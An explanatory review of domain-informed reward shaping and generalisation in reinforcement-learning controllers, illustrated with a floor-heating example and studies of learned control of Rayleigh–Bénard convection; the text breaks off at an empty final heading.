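# Domain-informed reward shaping and generalisation in reinforcement-learning controllers

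## What do shaping, overfitting and generalisation mean for a learned controller?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers, which read sensors and set heaters, valves or motors. The simplest reward a designer can write is a task reward, which rewards only the final result the designer wants. Reward shaping adds further terms to guide the learning. When those terms come from knowledge of the particular problem, the shaping is domain-informed.

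A controller usually has to work under conditions that its training did not include, and learned controllers are often bad at this. In *Building2Building*, a collection of 6,000 simulated buildings for testing heating and cooling controllers, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) describe learned policies as brittle when the dynamics or the goals change. Shaping may help. In *Improving the Robustness of Control of Chaotic Convective Flows*, Straat, Markmann and colleagues (2025) trained agents to calm the convection in a fluid layer heated from below, and reported that a domain-informed reward term improved control of flows the agents had not met. It is harder to say exactly what improved and why, partly because researchers use "overfitting" and "generalisation" for several different things.

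### The learning loop

One example is a room heated by a gas boiler, which sends hot water through pipes in a thick concrete floor. People use the room from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and want it between 20 and 23 °C. Gas costs money, and each start adds a cost because it wears the boiler a little. Every ten minutes the controller decides whether to run the boiler.

The state is everything that affects what happens next: air temperature, floor temperature, outdoor temperature, the hour, and whether the boiler is already on. The action is to run the boiler or not. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the system moves to a new state. The policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. This controller has no floor sensor, so its policy can use only the other variables.

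The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards count. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or about 17 hours for the heater, and a saving six hours from now counts at 70% of its value. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, or 100 minutes, and the same saving counts at 2%. An agent with the shorter horizon therefore has almost no reason to warm the floor at 4 a.m. to make a saving in the late morning.

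Most of the controllers discussed here learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy for a while, adjusts it towards the actions that turned out better than expected, and repeats. One neural network, the policy network, produces the action probabilities, and another, the value network, estimates the expected return from each state. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in one round. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The limit also means that PPO mostly refines its existing strategy.

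### Task reward and shaped reward

Let C be the heater's cost in one step: the degrees by which an occupied room is too cold or too warm, plus the gas, plus any start, each with a weight. Published heating rewards look much the same. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) combines weighted energy use with a penalty that grows linearly outside 20 to 26 °C, while Taboga and colleagues square the distance from a target temperature. To make different rooms comparable, divide by C₀, the average cost per step of an ordinary thermostat in the same room:

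task reward = 1 − C/C₀

An average of 0 means the controller does no better than the thermostat, and 0.3 means its cost is 30% lower. Straat and colleagues use the same formula, with heat transport in place of cost and the uncontrolled flow in place of the thermostat.

Now suppose a heating engineer knows that a floor at about 26 °C by morning will carry the room through most of the day with the boiler off. The simulator used for training knows the floor temperature F, even though the finished controller will not. So the engineer can write a domain-informed term and mix it in:

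shaped reward = (1 − α)·(1 − C/C₀) + α·(1 − |F − 26|/10)

The weight α sets how much the hint counts. At α = 0 the agent learns only from the task reward, which makes it an uninformed agent. The convection study uses the same mixture structure, with α = 0.25 for the main results.

A hint of this kind can change which policy is optimal. With α close to 1, the best policy keeps the floor at 26 °C in July. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions of shaping, which differ on whether the optimal policy may change. The broader one covers any supplemental reward that makes a problem easier to learn, while the narrower one covers only reward changes that leave the optimal policy as it was. Potential-based shaping meets the narrower definition by adding the discounted change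 in a score assigned to each state. The heater's hint and the convection term meet only the broader one. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists changes to the reward as one route to generalisation, alongside changes to the algorithm, the observations, the dynamics and the policy.

An agent must be evaluated on the task reward, whatever reward it was trained on. Otherwise a controller that keeps the floor warm but wastes gas would look successful. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) train agents on a shaped reward and evaluate them on the unshaped one. Shaping might have any of three effects, and each needs its own evidence: it might let an agent reach the same policy sooner, lead it to a different policy, or bring its performance on unseen conditions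 closer to its performance in training.

### Conditions and the generalisation gap

The usual mathematical description of a control problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rule by which one state leads to the next, the reward, and a distribution of starting states. One such process describes one room. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) provides a way to describe many rooms. It defines a set of processes that share their states and actions but differ in a fixed parameter, the context. The paper's example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age and gender. For the heater, the context would be the insulation, the floor's thickness and the boiler's power.

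*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also requires the context to stay the same within an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The context may change between episodes, and the agent may or may not observe it. Each condition in which a controller runs therefore consists of an initial state and the system's physical parameters.

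Write J(π, S) for the expected return of policy π, in task reward, averaged over a set of conditions S. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

gap(π) = J(π, training conditions) − J(π, unseen conditions)

A small gap does not prove that a controller is good, since a policy that copies the ordinary thermostat scores 0 in every room and therefore has a gap of 0. The gap can also mislead if the unseen conditions are easier or harder than the training ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at performance on the unseen conditions and using the gap as an extra measure. Usaratniwart and colleagues point out that a gap typically appears even when training and test conditions come from the same distribution, because the training set is small.

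"Unseen" covers quite different demands. The heater might meet its own training room on a night that begins at 17.4 °C, a starting temperature it has not had before. That is an unseen initial state, and the physics has not changed. Or it might meet a room with a thin wooden floor that stores hardly any heat, so that warming the floor overnight achieves nothing. That room belongs to another regime, a range of physical parameters in which the system behaves in a characteristic way. (A room with 10% worse insulation is also new, but the same strategy would still work there, so the regime is the same.)

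Straat and colleagues test the two demands separately. For each heating strength, they generated 37 starting flows, used 20 for training and 5 for choosing the best version of the agent, and kept 12 for the final test. In another experiment, they took agents trained at one heating strength and tested them at strengths ten times lower and ten times higher. Tests of changed physics are rarer. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the states, 19 vary the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone.

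The new condition can also lie within the range of the training conditions (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). If the training nights began anywhere from 15 to 20 °C, a start at 17.4 °C is interpolation, while a start at 8 °C after a winter holiday is extrapolation, even though the room is the same. An in-between case is a new combination of familiar values, such as a thick floor in a draughty room when all the draughty training rooms had thin floors.

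*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) applied this distinction to six simulated control tasks. Each task had a default version, a version with parameters drawn from a range around the default, and an extreme version with parameters outside that range. Extrapolation proved harder than interpolation. Current practice still tests the two separately. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) draws 20 contexts for training, 20 for tests inside the training range and 20 for tests outside it, and reports a score for each set.

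### Overfitting and local optima

An agent overfits when its performance keeps improving in its training conditions but stays flat or worsens in unseen ones. In an example from heating research, Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained one PPO controller on a single simulated zone and another on many randomly varied zones. When their reported percentages are converted to the heater's scale, the single-zone controller saved about 73% of the thermostat's cost in its own zone but only about 18% in a zone with different dynamics, a gap of 0.55. The controller with varied training saved 70% and 60% in the same two zones. The second zone was no harder, since a planner with an exact model of it would also have saved about 73% there. The comparison uses only one other zone and a preliminary training run, so the size of the gap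 is tentative.

A local optimum is a strategy that no small change improves, although a quite different strategy is better even on the training conditions. Suppose the heater's agent has learned to run the boiler in short bursts whenever the air drops below 20 °C. One extra burst at 3 a.m. uses gas and adds a start, and its heat is gone before anyone arrives. Only a long run of bursts warms the concrete enough to avoid starts during the day. If the policy fires the boiler at night with probability 0.1 per step, independently each time, three unbroken hours of heating occur with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so in practice the agent will never discover that they are worthwhile.

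DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, give a small example of this trap. A system can be in a left or a right state. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and crossing in either direction costs 2. The policy has one adjustable number θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state, and each cost is multiplied by 0.8 for every step into the future. Averaged over their mix of starting states, always choosing left costs 5.4 in total and always choosing right costs 1.2. Yet an agent that starts on the left and tries "right" just once must cross and then cross back, for a total cost of 6.8 instead of the 5 for staying. The benefit appears only after several choices of "right" in a row, and for small θ the probability of m of them is about θᵐ, too small to affect the slope. So the cost rises as θ leaves 0, peaks near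 0.32, and then falls. DeWeese and Qu trace such traps to policies that cannot tell all the states apart, as with a missing floor sensor, and to poor exploration. Without those problems, learning of this type converges to the best policy.

PPO falls into such traps in practice. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) reports that, in a small four-room maze, PPO settled on always heading through the top rooms, even when noise had pushed the agent towards the bottom route and continuing that way was better. A variant that evaluates each policy for longer found the optimum. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), PPO with a naive reward quickly settled on a poor policy. A bonus for random behaviour prevented this early settling but gave too little guidance towards a better policy.

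The learning curves of the two failures look quite different. Here are invented scores for three heater policies, as savings relative to the thermostat, with five training rooms and twenty unseen ones:

| Policy | Rooms | Round 100 | Round 300 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted: heats by a fixed timetable | training | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| | unseen | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Stuck: short bursts when the air is cold | training | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
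| | unseen | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Adaptive: heats before dawn until the air reaches 22.5 °C | training | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| | unseen | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The timetable runs the boiler from 3:10 to 7:20 because those times suit the five training rooms. Its training score keeps rising while its score elsewhere collapses. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows this pattern for PPO on a simulated two-legged walker, where both scores rise at first and then diverge. It concludes that choosing a policy by its training score will often pick the one that generalises worst. Keeping the version from round 300 would have preserved most of the heater's performance. More training rooms would probably help too. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels of a video game overfitted substantially,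 and agents trained on 16,000 still overfitted noticeably.

Neither remedy helps the stuck policy much. Its curves are flat and close together, and its gap of 0.01 is the smallest in the table. Suppose the hint about the floor turns it into the adaptive policy. The score in unseen rooms rises from 0.11 to 0.35, and the gap widens from 0.01 to 0.03. If the same hint instead keeps an agent from learning the timetable, the gap shrinks from 0.34 to 0.03 and the training score drops slightly. An abstract could report either outcome as "improved generalisation", but the hint narrows the gap only in the second case.

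Straat and colleagues found that their uninformed agents tended to overfit the training set and, in all but the most weakly heated flows, "remained stuck in simpler strategies".

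## What strategies did a convection controller learn with and without domain knowledge?

Straat and colleagues wanted to calm a flow that organises itself into a pattern of rising and sinking currents. A controller can weaken the flow either by pushing against the existing pattern, which is simpler, or by changing the pattern into one that carries less heat. The strategy an agent learned depended on its reward and on how strongly the heating drove the flow. The same four researchers had already tried the extra reward term in an April 2025 study, with the same simulated fluid and nearly the same set-up.

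### Convection cells

Rayleigh–Bénard convection occurs in a fluid layer between a warm plate below and a cool plate above. Fluid at the bottom warms, becomes lighter and rises, then cools at the top plate and sinks again. If the temperature difference is small, viscosity and heat diffusion suppress this motion, and heat crosses the layer by conduction alone. The Rayleigh number (Ra) compares the driving force with these two brakes:

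Ra = g·β·ΔT·H³ / (ν·κ)

Here g is gravity, β is how much the fluid expands as it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference, H is the depth of the layer, ν is the viscosity and κ is the rate at which heat diffuses. The two studies cover four Rayleigh numbers: 10⁴, 10⁵, 10⁶ and 5×10⁶. Going from the lowest to the highest would take a temperature difference 500 times as large, or a layer about eight times as deep.

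Convection begins once Ra passes a critical value, which was about 10³ in the narrow box of *Controlling Rayleigh-Bénard convection via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first work to apply reinforcement learning to this problem. The moving fluid forms convection cells. In the studies by Straat and colleagues, a cell is one plume of rising fluid with a roll turning on each side. Some other papers count every roll as a cell, so they find four cells where these studies find two. The simulated layer is 2π wide and 2 high, and fluid that leaves on the left or right comes back on the opposite side. The layer usually holds two cells, which settle into a steady state at Ra = 10⁴. At 10⁵ the uncontrolled flow is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting flow grow into large ones, and at the two highest Ra values the flow is moderately turbulent.

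The Nusselt number (Nu) measures how much heat the moving fluid carries, relative to conduction. For the uncontrolled flow it is 3.9 at Ra = 10⁴ and 19.8 at 5×10⁶. It grows roughly with the cube root of Ra, so a controller starts from a much higher Nu when the driving is stronger. Papers also scale Nu differently, so percentage reductions are easier to compare than raw values.

### Twelve heaters and 1,152 measurements

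The controller sets the temperatures of 12 heaters along the bottom plate. In the simulation's units, the top plate has temperature 1. Each heater can range from 1.25 to 2.75, but their average must stay at 2. Without that rule, an agent could trivially stop the heat flow by setting every heater to the top plate's temperature.

Plotzki and Peitz (2026) use the same limits in *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* and explain how the network's outputs become temperatures. The program subtracts the average of the 12 outputs from each one and scales the result to fit the range. If the network outputs 1 for one heater and 0 for the others, the first heater goes to 2.69 and the other eleven drop to 1.94. So the agent can shift heat along the plate, but it cannot cool the whole plate.

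The observations come from an 8 by 48 grid of sensors. Each sensor measures temperature and horizontal and vertical velocity, and the policy network receives the resulting 3 × 8 × 48 = 1,152 numbers as one list. In the first study, this network was small, with two layers of 64 units.

Each episode starts after convection has developed for 400 time units. The agent then sets the heaters every 1.5 time units, 200 times in all. In the first study, the researchers used PPO to train each agent for 400,000 actions, or 2,000 episodes. The discount factor was 0.99, which gives a horizon of about half an episode. They trained separate agents at each of the four Rayleigh numbers and tested them on starting flows not used in training.

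### Pushing against two cells, or merging them

Laboratory experiments on convection usually rely on proportional-derivative (PD) control, a simple linear rule, and both studies use it as the baseline. The rule takes the vertical velocity w at mid-height above each point of the plate, together with the rate w′ at which it is changing, and sets the change in temperature at that point to

a = k_p·w + k_d·w′

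Straat and colleagues set the gains k_p to −970 and k_d to −2000, then fit the result to the heaters' limits. Because both gains are negative, the plate becomes cooler under rising fluid and warmer under sinking fluid. This makes the sinking fluid more buoyant and removes some of the heat that drives the rising plume, so both currents slow down. At Ra = 10⁴, Nu falls from 3.9 to about 3.1. The two cells stay in place, and the controller has to keep counteracting them.

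The better strategy came from an earlier learned controller. In *Effective control of two-dimensional Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, Vignon, Rabault and colleagues (2023) trained ten local agents with a shared policy at Ra = 10⁴. The agents began much as the PD rule does, by heating under the sinking plumes and cooling under the rising ones. They continued until the weakened cells broke up and recombined into a single cell, which persisted after the researchers switched the control off. On the paper's scale, Nu was 2.68 for the original two cells and about 2.1 for the single cell under control, and it settled at 2.05 without control. The layer therefore has two stable patterns at this Rayleigh number, and a controller mainly needs to move the flow from two cells to one.

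Fewer, larger rolls carry less heat. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control*, explain that merging reduces the rolls' contact with the thin layers of fluid next to the plates, where heat enters and leaves, and that the plumes also strike the opposite plate less strongly. Straat and colleagues add that a merged flow has fewer structures turning against each other and moves more slowly overall, which makes Nu steadier as well as lower. Steadiness is useful in itself in some applications, such as crystal growth, where unstable convection can spoil the material.

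### A reward for bringing the cells together

The task reward in both studies has the same form as the heater's:

task reward = 1 − Nu/Nu_base

where Nu_base is the average Nu of the uncontrolled flow at the same Rayleigh number. Nothing in this formula refers to cells.

The first study found that PPO agents often got stuck in a strategy like the PD rule's, and that training an agent to merge cells took a lot of effort. The researchers therefore added a term for the distance between cells. They located the cells by finding the peaks in upward velocity along a horizontal line at mid-height, and assumed that each peak was the centre of a cell. The distance between two peaks is the shorter way around the layer. For example, peaks at 0.5 and 5.5 are 5.0 apart directly but 2π − 5.0 ≈ 1.28 apart across the joined edges, so the cell distance is 1.28. If there were more than two peaks, the researchers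 used the largest distance between any pair, and if there was only one, they set the distance to 0.

The largest possible distance is π, half the width of the layer. The domain-informed term, 1 − celldist/π, is therefore 0 when two cells sit on opposite sides and 1 when only one cell is left. For the peaks at 0.5 and 5.5 it is 0.59. The complete formula mixes the two terms as the heater's shaped reward does:

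shaped reward = (1 − α)·(1 − Nu/Nu_base) + α·(1 − celldist/π)

The researchers tried α = 0.25 and α = 0.5. Straat and colleagues settled on 0.25, which worked reliably at all four Rayleigh numbers.

The table below compares the two rewards at Ra = 10⁴. The half-merged row assumes that bringing the cells closer together has not yet reduced heat transport.

| State of the flow | Nu | Cell distance | Task reward | Shaped reward |
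|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells, no control | 3.9 | π | 0 | 0 |
| Two cells, heating between them | 3.1 | π | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Half-merged cells | 3.1 | π/2 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| One cell | 2.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The task reward is no higher in the half-merged state (third row) than under the two-cell strategy, and it rises from 0.21 to 0.33 only when the merge is complete. The shaped reward is already 0.28 in the half-merged state, compared with 0.15 for the two-cell strategy, so each small move of one cell towards the other brings an immediate gain. This holds even if the convection gets worse for a while, because Nu in the half-merged state could climb to 3.75, almost the uncontrolled value, before the shaped reward fell back to 0.15.

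The benefit also arrives late in an episode, which makes it harder to find. In one run by Vignon and colleagues, the fully trained controller merged the cells after about 115 time units, while a version with less training needed about 215. The first study's example agent took under 60 time units, or 40 actions.

For a rough estimate of this delay's effect, suppose a merge takes 40 actions, during which the agent gives up the two-cell strategy and Nu returns to 3.9. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the episode, staying with two cells gives a return of about 21 in task reward, and a successful merge gives 22. If the agent abandons the attempt after 40 actions and goes back to two cells, the return is only 14. Most attempts fail early in training, so the agent mainly learns to avoid them.

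With the shaped reward, keeping two cells gives a return of 15, and merging them gives 37 if they approach each other at a steady pace. Bringing the cells only halfway together and holding them there, with Nu back at 3.1, still gives about 21. A partial merge now beats keeping two cells, and PPO can improve on it in small steps.

The merging term is large relative to the reward for reducing heat transport, though. A full merge adds α to the shaped reward, while the weight on heat transport is 1 − α. At α = 0.25, merging the cells therefore raises the reward as much as cutting Nu by a third of its uncontrolled value, which is the whole reduction that the best agents achieved at Ra = 10⁴. At α = 0.5, it would raise the reward as much as eliminating Nu altogether. The shaped reward strongly favours merging whether or not it reduces heat transport, so a high rate of merging is weak evidence that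 the term is useful. Its usefulness should be judged by Nu and its steadiness.

### With weak driving, both kinds of agent merged the cells

At Ra = 10⁴, the uninformed agent learned the one-cell strategy. In the first study, it reduced Nu by 33%, to 2.6, while the PD rule reduced Nu by about 20%.

After merging the cells, the uninformed agent went on to widen the single cell, which reduced convection further, but sometimes the cell became so wide that it split in two. In an example from the second study, the split came at time 270, shortly before the end of the episode, and briefly disturbed Nu. The first study reports that such splits did not worsen the average return, so the agent had no incentive to avoid them. The shaped reward penalises them. If a single cell splits into two distant ones while Nu stays at 2.6, the shaped reward drops from 0.50 to 0.25, but the task reward remains 0.33.

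The domain-informed agent merged the cells in every test episode at this Rayleigh number, and it did so earlier than the uninformed agent. Straat and colleagues counted only the episodes in which the uninformed agent merged the cells, so if it failed in some, the comparison understates how far behind it was. The domain-informed agent also almost eliminated the variation in Nu over the last 40 actions of each episode.

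Other groups have confirmed that an agent can discover merging at Ra = 10⁴ from the task reward alone. Plotzki and Peitz used nearly the same set-up, but with different simulation software and no reward term for cell distance. All their agents learned to merge cells, and the one trained entirely on the full simulation lowered Nu by 32%, from 4.00 to 2.74.

Vignon and colleagues had less success with a single agent controlling all the heaters. It stopped improving after about 150 episodes, and after 350 it had reduced Nu by only 5% without merging the two cells. Cavallazzi and colleagues attribute such failures to the policy network. They argue that a network that receives the sensor readings as one long list does not preserve the information about which sensors are next to each other. They used convolutional networks, which process neighbouring readings together, and their single agent merged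 the cells within 350 episodes.

That explanation is probably incomplete. Plotzki and Peitz also fed their network a flat list, and it had only one hidden layer of 64 units, but it still learned to merge cells in about 2,000 episodes. Longer training seems to be enough. Cavallazzi and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm and penalised abrupt heater settings, so their success can't be attributed to the network alone. At Ra = 10⁴, the domain-informed term makes merging quicker to learn and the result steadier, but an agent with enough training can learn to merge cells without it.

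### For agents trained at 10⁵, shaping changed the strategy

The agents trained at Ra = 10⁵ differed most clearly. The uninformed agent almost never merged the cells, although in the first study an uninformed agent trained at 10⁴ could merge them at 10⁵. It learned a slight variation of the PD strategy, heating between the two cells, and the flow stayed unsteady. Straat and colleagues report that more random exploration during training helped somewhat but made training much longer. The domain-informed agent merged the cells in every test episode and turned a flow that is chaotic without control into a steady one with a constant Nu.

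Yet the first study describes the reductions in average heat transport with and without shaping as comparable. In the project's code repository, HammerLabML's *Control of Rayleigh-Bénard Convection*, the researchers also write that both agents achieve a similar average reduction at Ra = 10⁵, although the resulting flows look very different.

The claim that the uninformed agents were stuck in a local optimum holds only if a quite different strategy would have scored better on the same reward. At Ra = 10⁴ the one-cell strategy clearly does, scoring 0.33 against 0.21. At Ra = 10⁵ the uninformed agent had already cut Nu by 15%, for a task reward of 0.15, and the domain-informed agent's merged flow did not clearly improve on that score. One reason may be that an average over the whole episode includes the time before the merge, when Nu is higher. Merging can still help at Ra = 10⁵, since the uninformed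 agent that had learned it at 10⁴ reduced Nu at 10⁵ by more than the uninformed agent trained at 10⁵ did. The agent trained at 10⁵ may therefore have been stuck.

The domain-informed agent's advantage at Ra = 10⁵ was a steadier flow, which the task reward does not measure directly. A flow that fluctuates around an average Nu of 5.9 earns the same average reward as one that stays at 5.9. An engineer who cares about fluctuations would therefore have reason to prefer the domain-informed agent, but also to include fluctuations in the task reward. Neither study trained an agent on a reward that penalised fluctuations but had no term for cells. Such an agent would help show whether the knowledge about merging was essential or the original reward had simply left out part of the goal.

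The sensors also differed slightly. Besides the grid, the domain-informed set-up used a dense line of velocity measurements at mid-height to calculate the cell distance. Straat and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the grid sensors alone would have been enough to estimate the distance. This seems reasonable for large, well-separated plumes, since the grid's 48 columns are only 0.13 apart in a layer 6.28 wide.

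### Above 10⁵, the difference almost vanished

At the two highest Rayleigh numbers, Straat and colleagues found only minor differences between agents trained with and without domain knowledge. Both mostly resorted to heating between the cells. In the first study, agents with the shaped reward still merged the cells in some episodes at Ra = 10⁶, and Nu varied considerably less in those episodes.

The heat-transport results below are for agents without shaping and all come from the first study. The strategies next to them come from both studies. The uncontrolled value at 10⁵ is calculated from the reported 15% reduction.

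| Ra | Nu without control | Nu with uninformed agent | Change | Uninformed agent | Domain-informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3.9 | 2.6 | −33% | merges cells, sometimes splits them again | always merges, steady Nu |
| 10⁵ | about 6.9 | 5.9 | −15% | heats between two cells, unsteady Nu | always merges, steady Nu |
| 10⁶ | 11.6 | 11.2 | −3% | heats between cells | mostly heats between cells, occasionally merges |
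| 5×10⁶ | 19.8 | 17.5 | −12% | heats between cells | heats between cells |

The first study summarises the last two rows as a reduction of around 10%, and the second study's abstract also gives 10% for chaotic flows. That is about right at 5×10⁶, but at 10⁶ the first study's own figures show a drop of only 3%, from 11.6 to 11.2. This drop is about as large as the standard deviation of either value (0.38 and 0.35), so the uninformed agent may have achieved very little at that Rayleigh number.

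The agents still did better than the PD rule, which raised Nu to 12.5 at Ra = 10⁶ and to 23.2 at 5×10⁶, 8% and 17% above the uncontrolled values. However, Straat and colleagues used a single pair of gains for every Rayleigh number, and gains chosen separately for turbulent flow might have performed better. *Controlling Rayleigh-Bénard convection via Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern in a narrow box. Linear control matched reinforcement learning up to Ra of about 10⁴, where it stopped being able to suppress convection completely, and did worse above that. The learned controller could suppress convection completely up to about 3×10⁴. The advantage over linear control therefore does not depend on shaping.

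It is less clear why the shaped reward stopped working. The first study suggests that turbulence makes merging cells harder to discover during training, and that other heater settings or a different interval between actions might help. The reward for merging is 0.25 at every Rayleigh number, so a smaller incentive does not explain the failure. Weak heaters alone do not explain it either, because a domain-informed agent trained at Ra = 10⁵ could merge cells at Ra = 10⁶.

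The way the program measures cell distance may also be part of the problem. It counts every upward peak as a cell, however weak. In a turbulent flow, one small updraught on the far side of the layer would bring the measured distance close to π and cancel almost the whole bonus for an otherwise merged cell. The agent would then receive a noisy signal where it most needed guidance. The first study notes that the peak detection might need tuning for turbulent flow, but neither study reports testing whether better detection would restore the merging.

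## Did the convection controllers work under conditions they had not met?

Straat and colleagues tested their agents on new starting flows at the Rayleigh number used in training, and on Rayleigh numbers not used in training. Agents trained with and without the domain-informed term coped with new starting flows. At the other Rayleigh numbers, the agents that had learned to merge convection cells did best, and one of them had been trained without the domain-informed term. The evidence that shaping reduces overfitting is much weaker.

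### Twelve new starting flows

Each starting flow grows from a motionless layer with a small disturbance. Straat and colleagues split their 37 flows at each Rayleigh number into 20 for training, 5 for validation and 12 for testing. The April 2025 study, whose code HammerLabML published, had 35 flows, split into 20, 5 and 10. Its agents trained on each training flow about 100 times. During training, the researchers repeatedly ran the current version on the validation flows, and they tested only the version with the highest average return on those flows.

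Many studies in this field are less careful. Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* that researchers often start every episode from the same flow, and that some, including Vignon and colleagues, test their controllers on the training flows.

The first study reports 10 test flows in its text but 20 in its figure captions. Only 10 of the 35 flows remain after training and validation, so either the captions are wrong, which seems more likely, or the results include flows from outside the test set.

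The agents performed consistently on the test flows. The uninformed agent's Nu was 2.6 (standard deviation 0.03) at Ra = 10⁴ and 5.9 (standard deviation 0.18) at Ra = 10⁵.

### How different are the new starts?

At Ra = 10⁴ the starts hardly differ. The uncontrolled flow has a Nu of 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.00, so the starts have apparently all settled into the same steady pair of cells. They differ mainly in where the cells sit, since the left and right edges of the layer join up and no position is favoured.

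A rough calculation suggests that the 20 training flows cover the possible starting positions closely. Two equal cells repeat every π along the layer, so a single shift between 0 and π describes each start. If the training shifts fall at random in that range, a new start lies on average (π/2)/21 ≈ 0.07 from the nearest one. This is about half the 0.13 spacing between sensor columns, and each heater is 0.52 wide. A typical new start therefore requires only very mild interpolation from the training starts.

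The network's structure makes the test harder than this suggests. If the flow moves sideways by one heater, every reading moves four sensor columns and reaches inputs with different weights. The correct heater settings also move by one place, but nothing in the network links the two shifts, so it has to learn the right response at each position separately. Its roughly 79,000 weights are more than enough to fit 20 positions without learning the general rule. A controller with the shift symmetry built in could not have this problem.

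Moving the whole flow sideways changes neither the cell distance nor Nu, which is an average over the whole layer. Both rewards are therefore the same for a flow and its shifted copy, so any advantage of the shaped reward, including less overfitting, must have another cause.

Above a Rayleigh number of 10⁴, the starting flows differ in their uncontrolled Nusselt number as well as in position. In the first study, the flow occasionally settled into a single cell without control. Ten or twelve test flows therefore cover much less of the variation there.

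### The evidence for overfitting

Straat and colleagues base their statement about overfitting on training curves at Ra = 10⁴ and 10⁵ in the paper's supplement. They add that the domain-informed agent is less prone to overfitting and generalises much better. Their main comparisons of cell merging and steadiness use only test episodes, which can show that one agent is better than another but not that either has a gap between training and test performance. The front page of HammerLabML's code repository shows example flows but no training scores.

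In the first study, agents trained with and without shaping reduced average heat transport by similar amounts on the test flows, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect of shaping on overfitting. If both agents scored 0.15 in task reward on those flows, and the gap between training and test scores was 0.05 for the uninformed agent and 0.01 for the domain-informed agent, their training scores would be 0.20 and 0.16. Shaping would then have narrowed the gap by lowering the training score, without further reducing heat transport on unseen flows.

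The gap between training and test performance also depends on which reward is used to measure it. The shaped reward gives Nu a weight of 0.75. If an agent merges the cells equally well on training and test flows, the merging term adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out of the gap. A gap of 0.04 in task reward is then a gap of 0.03 in shaped reward for the same controller.

Selecting agents by validation score also limits the effect of overfitting. If an agent begins to overfit halfway through training, the researchers keep an earlier version, so the decline has little effect on the test results. This would explain how an uninformed agent could overfit during training and still do well on new flows at 10⁴. A score from five validation flows is noisy, though, especially when the flow is chaotic.

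Merging could plausibly narrow the gap because episodes that start differently end in the same steady single cell, so their starting conditions matter little. Heating between two cells at 10⁵ leaves the flow unsteady, so small differences between starts can keep growing. An agent could then gain by adapting to the particular sequences of its 20 training flows. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

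### Agents at other Rayleigh numbers

The researchers also ran trained agents at new Rayleigh numbers without retraining them. The agents receive only temperatures and velocities, so they have no direct information about the change in Rayleigh number. The table combines the results of both studies.

| Reward in training | Trained at | Run at 10⁴ | Run at 10⁵ | Run at 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10⁴ | merges cells | merges cells and beats the uninformed agent trained there | fails |
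| Task reward | 10⁵ | lowers Nu without merging | heats between the cells | no consistent merging |
| Shaped reward | 10⁵ | merges cells, steady Nu | merges cells, steady Nu | merges consistently, Nu varies less |

The uninformed agent trained at 10⁵ reduced Nu at every Rayleigh number in the first study, but by less than agents trained at each one. At 10⁶, even the agent trained there reduced Nu by only about 3%, so there was little improvement for the 10⁵ agent to reproduce.

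The domain-informed agent trained at 10⁵ did better at 10⁶ than the one trained at 10⁶, mainly in that it merged the cells more often and kept Nu steadier. Straat and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and suggest that the agent learns a better policy in a less chaotic flow because training is easier there. They show a lower Nu at 10⁶ in an example episode, but the comparison does not establish how much average heat transport fell across the test set.

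The first study also found that single cells at higher Rayleigh numbers were less stable under transferred agents than under agents trained at those numbers. This may be compatible with the later result. An agent trained at a Rayleigh number of 10⁶ merges the cells only occasionally, but it may hold the merged cell more steadily when it does. The transferred agent merges them consistently, which could make it steadier on average.

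### Merging is what carries over

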